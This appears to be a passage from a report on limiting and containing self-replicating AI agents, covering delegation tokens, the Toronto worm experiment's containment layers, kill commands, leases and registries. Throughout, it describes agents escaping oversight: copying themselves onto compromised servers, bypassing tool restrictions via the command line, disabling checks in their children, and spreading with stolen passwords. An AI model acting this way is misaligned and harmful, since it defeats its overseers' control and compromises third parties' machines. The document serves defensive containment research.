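Now suppose D finds a security flaw in another company's server and installs a copy of itself, E, there. D doesn't sign a token for E, and no service checks E's depth. E is a third-generation agent, but the token system has no record of it.

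To enforce a limit on copies, a network must check every way of starting a new agent. This applies a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation in 1975: every access to something protected must pass through a check. A harness can easily check the function that creates helpers, but an agent may also be able to start another from the command line, on a rented server or on someone else's machine that it has taken over.

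Suresh and Gao explicitly assume that an attacker can't bypass the gateway. *Bounded Agents* assumes that an attacker can't act outside the session in which the infrastructure tracks its budget. These assumptions are reasonable for a company's own agent platform, but E is outside both the gateway and the session.

Takashita's tests show how much a partial check can miss. After every tool named for a particular effect was removed from a coding agent, the agent could still produce 5 of 10 effects through the command line. In a trading program with eight planted gaps, a check that traced possible routes through the code found all eight, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden text, found two. Takashita built these test systems, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but the command line is a common way around restrictions on named tools.

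A network can try to limit copies by denying a replica what it needs once it arrives. Checkpoints can't cover every security flaw, because nobody has a complete list of them.

| What a replica may need | How a network could deny it | What could get around this |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hosts run only registered programs | Taking over the host and its list of permitted programs |
| Credentials | Services reject requests without a valid chain of tokens | Using passwords or keys found on a captured machine |
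| Connections | Equipment outside the host blocks unregistered programs | Sending traffic through a registered program |

A network could stop a replica from spreading further by completely denying it either computing power or connections. Denying it credentials might not be enough, because an agent that exploits security flaws doesn't always need to log in.

The practical difficulty is recognising the replica, because networks usually identify machines, not the programs running on them. If E takes over a registered web server, its traffic comes from a registered machine. The network could query the server's operating system to find out which program is sending, but E can falsify the answer if it has administrator rights. So the check has to run somewhere E can't reach, such as in a hypervisor or on separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) mentions an NVIDIA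 platform that isolates each agent and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. Such a product protects only the machines it is installed on.

Even extensive limits are ineffective if agents can bypass them. AI Replication Sandbox's *Threat Model & Limitations* describes a simulation in which a controller limits generations, the number of replicas and how often an agent can copy itself. It acknowledges that agents can bypass the controller because they run in the same process, and that the simulation records network restrictions without applying them. These problems are acceptable in a tool for testing rules, but a real deployment would have to fix them before any of the limits could contain an agent.

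### How the Toronto researchers contained their worm

The researchers behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* assumed that an agent could disable any protection inside a virtual machine it controlled. They therefore put all enforcement outside those machines, in four layers:

- A firewall on the computers that ran the virtual machines blocked all outgoing traffic except a few permitted kinds.
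- A proxy answered requests for web pages and software with copies saved beforehand, so the network appeared to have internet access.
- Further rules cut the laboratory's own servers off from the internet, in case a request got past the proxy.
- A service issued launch permits. It refused requests from outside the test network and stopped issuing permits if any containment rule had changed.

The launch permit, which included the environment check that some agents disabled in their children, was only a precaution. The researchers relied on the other three layers to contain the worm, and those layers didn't count copies. Agents could copy themselves freely among the 33 machines but couldn't reach any others.

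Blocking everything by default with a firewall is much simpler than tracking parent and child programs, because the firewall doesn't need to know which programs are replicas. But nothing inside the firewall can then use the real internet, which many useful agents need.

Complete mediation was difficult even in a closed laboratory. The firewall let web traffic through to the proxy, so the researchers needed two more safeguards to keep encrypted web traffic from leaving. A program also checked an essential routing rule every 60 seconds and restored it when needed. After the experiments, the researchers found that an agent could have sent one-way messages with a false return address to a few services on the hypervisor's host. They rated the severity as low, and the gap wouldn't have allowed a normal two-way connection.

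No agent escaped. That is good evidence that the design works against agents like these, which attacked applications and operating systems. It is much weaker evidence that the design would work against an agent that could find a new flaw in the hypervisor, on which the whole design depends.

### Kill commands and leases

When the Toronto researchers tried to stop one run by hand, they missed a process that still had the administrators' passwords. It shared the passwords with its new copies, which produced a second wave of replication. The test network was contained, so the mistake affected nothing outside it.

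A kill command has to reach every copy. If each attempt to stop a copy works 99% of the time, at least one copy is left running in about 18% of cases when there are 20 copies, and in 95% when there are 300. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody checks afterwards, but they also leave out copies made during the shutdown. The operator needs a complete list of copies, which is missing when replicas have no recorded parents.

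A lease, by contrast, is a permission to run that ends unless an outside party renews it. Suppose the hypervisor had paused any virtual machine whose lease the researchers' control system had not renewed in the past ten minutes. Once the researchers stopped renewing leases, every machine would have stopped within ten minutes, including the one with the missed process. The researchers wouldn't have needed to know which machines contained replicas.

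The host must enforce the lease, because an agent that holds its own lease could ignore it. Someone would also need to clean the machines before restarting them, because the disk could still contain a mechanism for restarting the agent, like those in two of the Toronto runs.

Leases can fail if renewal is too easy. In AI Replication Sandbox, each agent regularly reports that it is still running, and the controller removes those that stop reporting. This removes crashed agents, but a runaway agent can keep reporting. To contain replicas, lease renewal must depend on someone other than the agent deciding that it should continue. A control system that renews the lease of any machine that seems healthy also renews the lease of every replica on that machine.

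The length of the lease is also a trade-off. If the renewal service fails for 15 minutes, ten-minute leases will stop every legitimate agent. A one-day lease would survive the outage, but a lineage in which each agent copies itself every 50 minutes could double 28 times before the lease expired. It makes sense to use both a kill command, which stops the known copies at once, and a lease, which stops the copies the command misses.

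Tokens, too, can be revoked or left to expire. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes cascading revocation in real time, so that withdrawing one token also withdraws those derived from it. The message has to reach the services that check tokens, which are easier to list than replicas. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft because services check tokens without contacting the issuer, and recommends short lifetimes instead. The draft suggests a maximum of 90 days but advises much shorter periods in practice. In Suresh and Gao's example policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds. When a token expires, a replica loses that permission but can keep running if it has its own model on a captured machine.

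### Telescript and the dishonest host

In the 1990s, General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that moved between computers while carrying out a task, such as comparing prices at several online shops. The company called these programs agents, although they had no language model. Each agent carried a permit that could limit its age, size and spending. The host ran the agent's program through an interpreter that tracked these amounts, so the agent couldn't simply give itself more time or money.

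This arrangement protected honest hosts from faulty or malicious agents, but it couldn't protect an agent's permit from a dishonest host, which controlled the interpreter and therefore the count. Such a host could skip the subtraction, save the agent on arrival and later restart it with its original allowance, or run many copies from one saved file.

A machine that a replica has taken over is a dishonest host in this sense. Signatures help somewhat, because the next honest host can detect a raised number. But an old, unaltered token still has a valid signature, and it doesn't show how many agents the host has started with it.

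Some computers' hardware can produce signed evidence of what software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. Niyikiza suggests adding it to the machines that issue and check tokens. Honest hosts could demand the same evidence before accepting an agent from elsewhere and reject agents from hosts that can't provide it, but they couldn't make those hosts keep an honest count.

### Depth limits in current standards

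By September 2026, several proposals for agent standards included a depth limit. Most of them build on OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf with limited permissions. OAuth can already exchange one token for another and record which agents handled the task before. But, as Niyikiza points out, services don't use that record to decide what to allow.

Niyikiza's draft from June puts the current and maximum depth in every token and lets each system set its own upper limit. Li (2026), a draft from July, defines a field for the maximum depth. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), from September, requires every token to include the current depth and the first token to include a maximum. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Delegation* documents a software library that checks chains of tokens against a maximum depth.

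The three drafts are Internet-Drafts, working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Niyikiza's was an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF. Not everyone agrees that a depth limit is needed, either. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), which lists requirements for a future agent protocol, prohibits permissions from widening from one agent to the next in a chain of delegation but sets no maximum length for the chain.

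These proposals limit how far authority can pass from agent to agent, but not how many copies of an agent can run. A company could adopt any of them in full and still have no record of a replica that never requested authority.

### Who could enforce a limit across organisations

Cloud providers are the most obvious candidates to enforce a limit, because they start the machines and can shut them down from outside. A provider could require a token with a valid depth before renting a server to an agent, and could end the rental unless a responsible customer renewed it. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a lineage that used three providers would have three separate counts unless the providers shared their records. Providers would also have to recognise which customers' programs were agents, and inspecting rented machines closely enough to find out would expose private data.

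Companies that sell access to models can refuse requests that lack a token or suspend an account whose agents multiply unexpectedly, without inspecting anyone's server. But these checks, like any counter a model's provider keeps, miss replicas that switch between stolen accounts or run an openly available model.

A registry could connect these separate views. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent as a legal object linked to a responsible person or organisation. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents and that revoking a registration should end an agent's authority. Their definition of an agent includes copies that agents make of themselves, so replicas would also need to be registered. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

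The work of running a registry depends on which agents have to register. If a company runs 1,000 jobs a day with 40 agents each, registering every agent would mean 40,000 entries a day. The checks themselves can be fast, as the results from *Bounded Agents* suggest, but someone has to keep the records accurate and deal with agents that the system wrongly turns away. Registering only the original agent would take less work, but the registry wouldn't show how many copies existed.

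Tracing parentage also reduces privacy. Reddy and colleagues want every agent in a chain to be able to identify who originally authorised the task. If a patient's agent hires another agent to translate a medical letter, the translator could learn who the patient is. A registry could issue a random identifier for each job and reveal the person behind it only after an incident, but the registry's operator could still link the identifier to the person.

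The most serious objection is that much suitable hardware belongs to organisations that may never take part. The Toronto researchers estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, and that most of them could each run their worm's model alone. Large cloud companies hold many of these GPUs and could enforce a common rule. The rest are spread among universities, businesses and countries with different laws.

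Partial coverage can still help. Suppose a replica would normally make R working copies on average, and a fraction c of its targets block all unregistered agents. If it chooses targets at random and has a fixed number of attempts, it makes R(1 − c) copies. Bringing that down to 1 requires c = 1 − 1/R, or 20% coverage when R is 1.25 and 80% when R is 5. An agent that can recognise protected machines may avoid them and use all its attempts on the others. Coverage would then reduce the number of machines it could reach but might not slow its spread among the unprotected ones until they began to run out.
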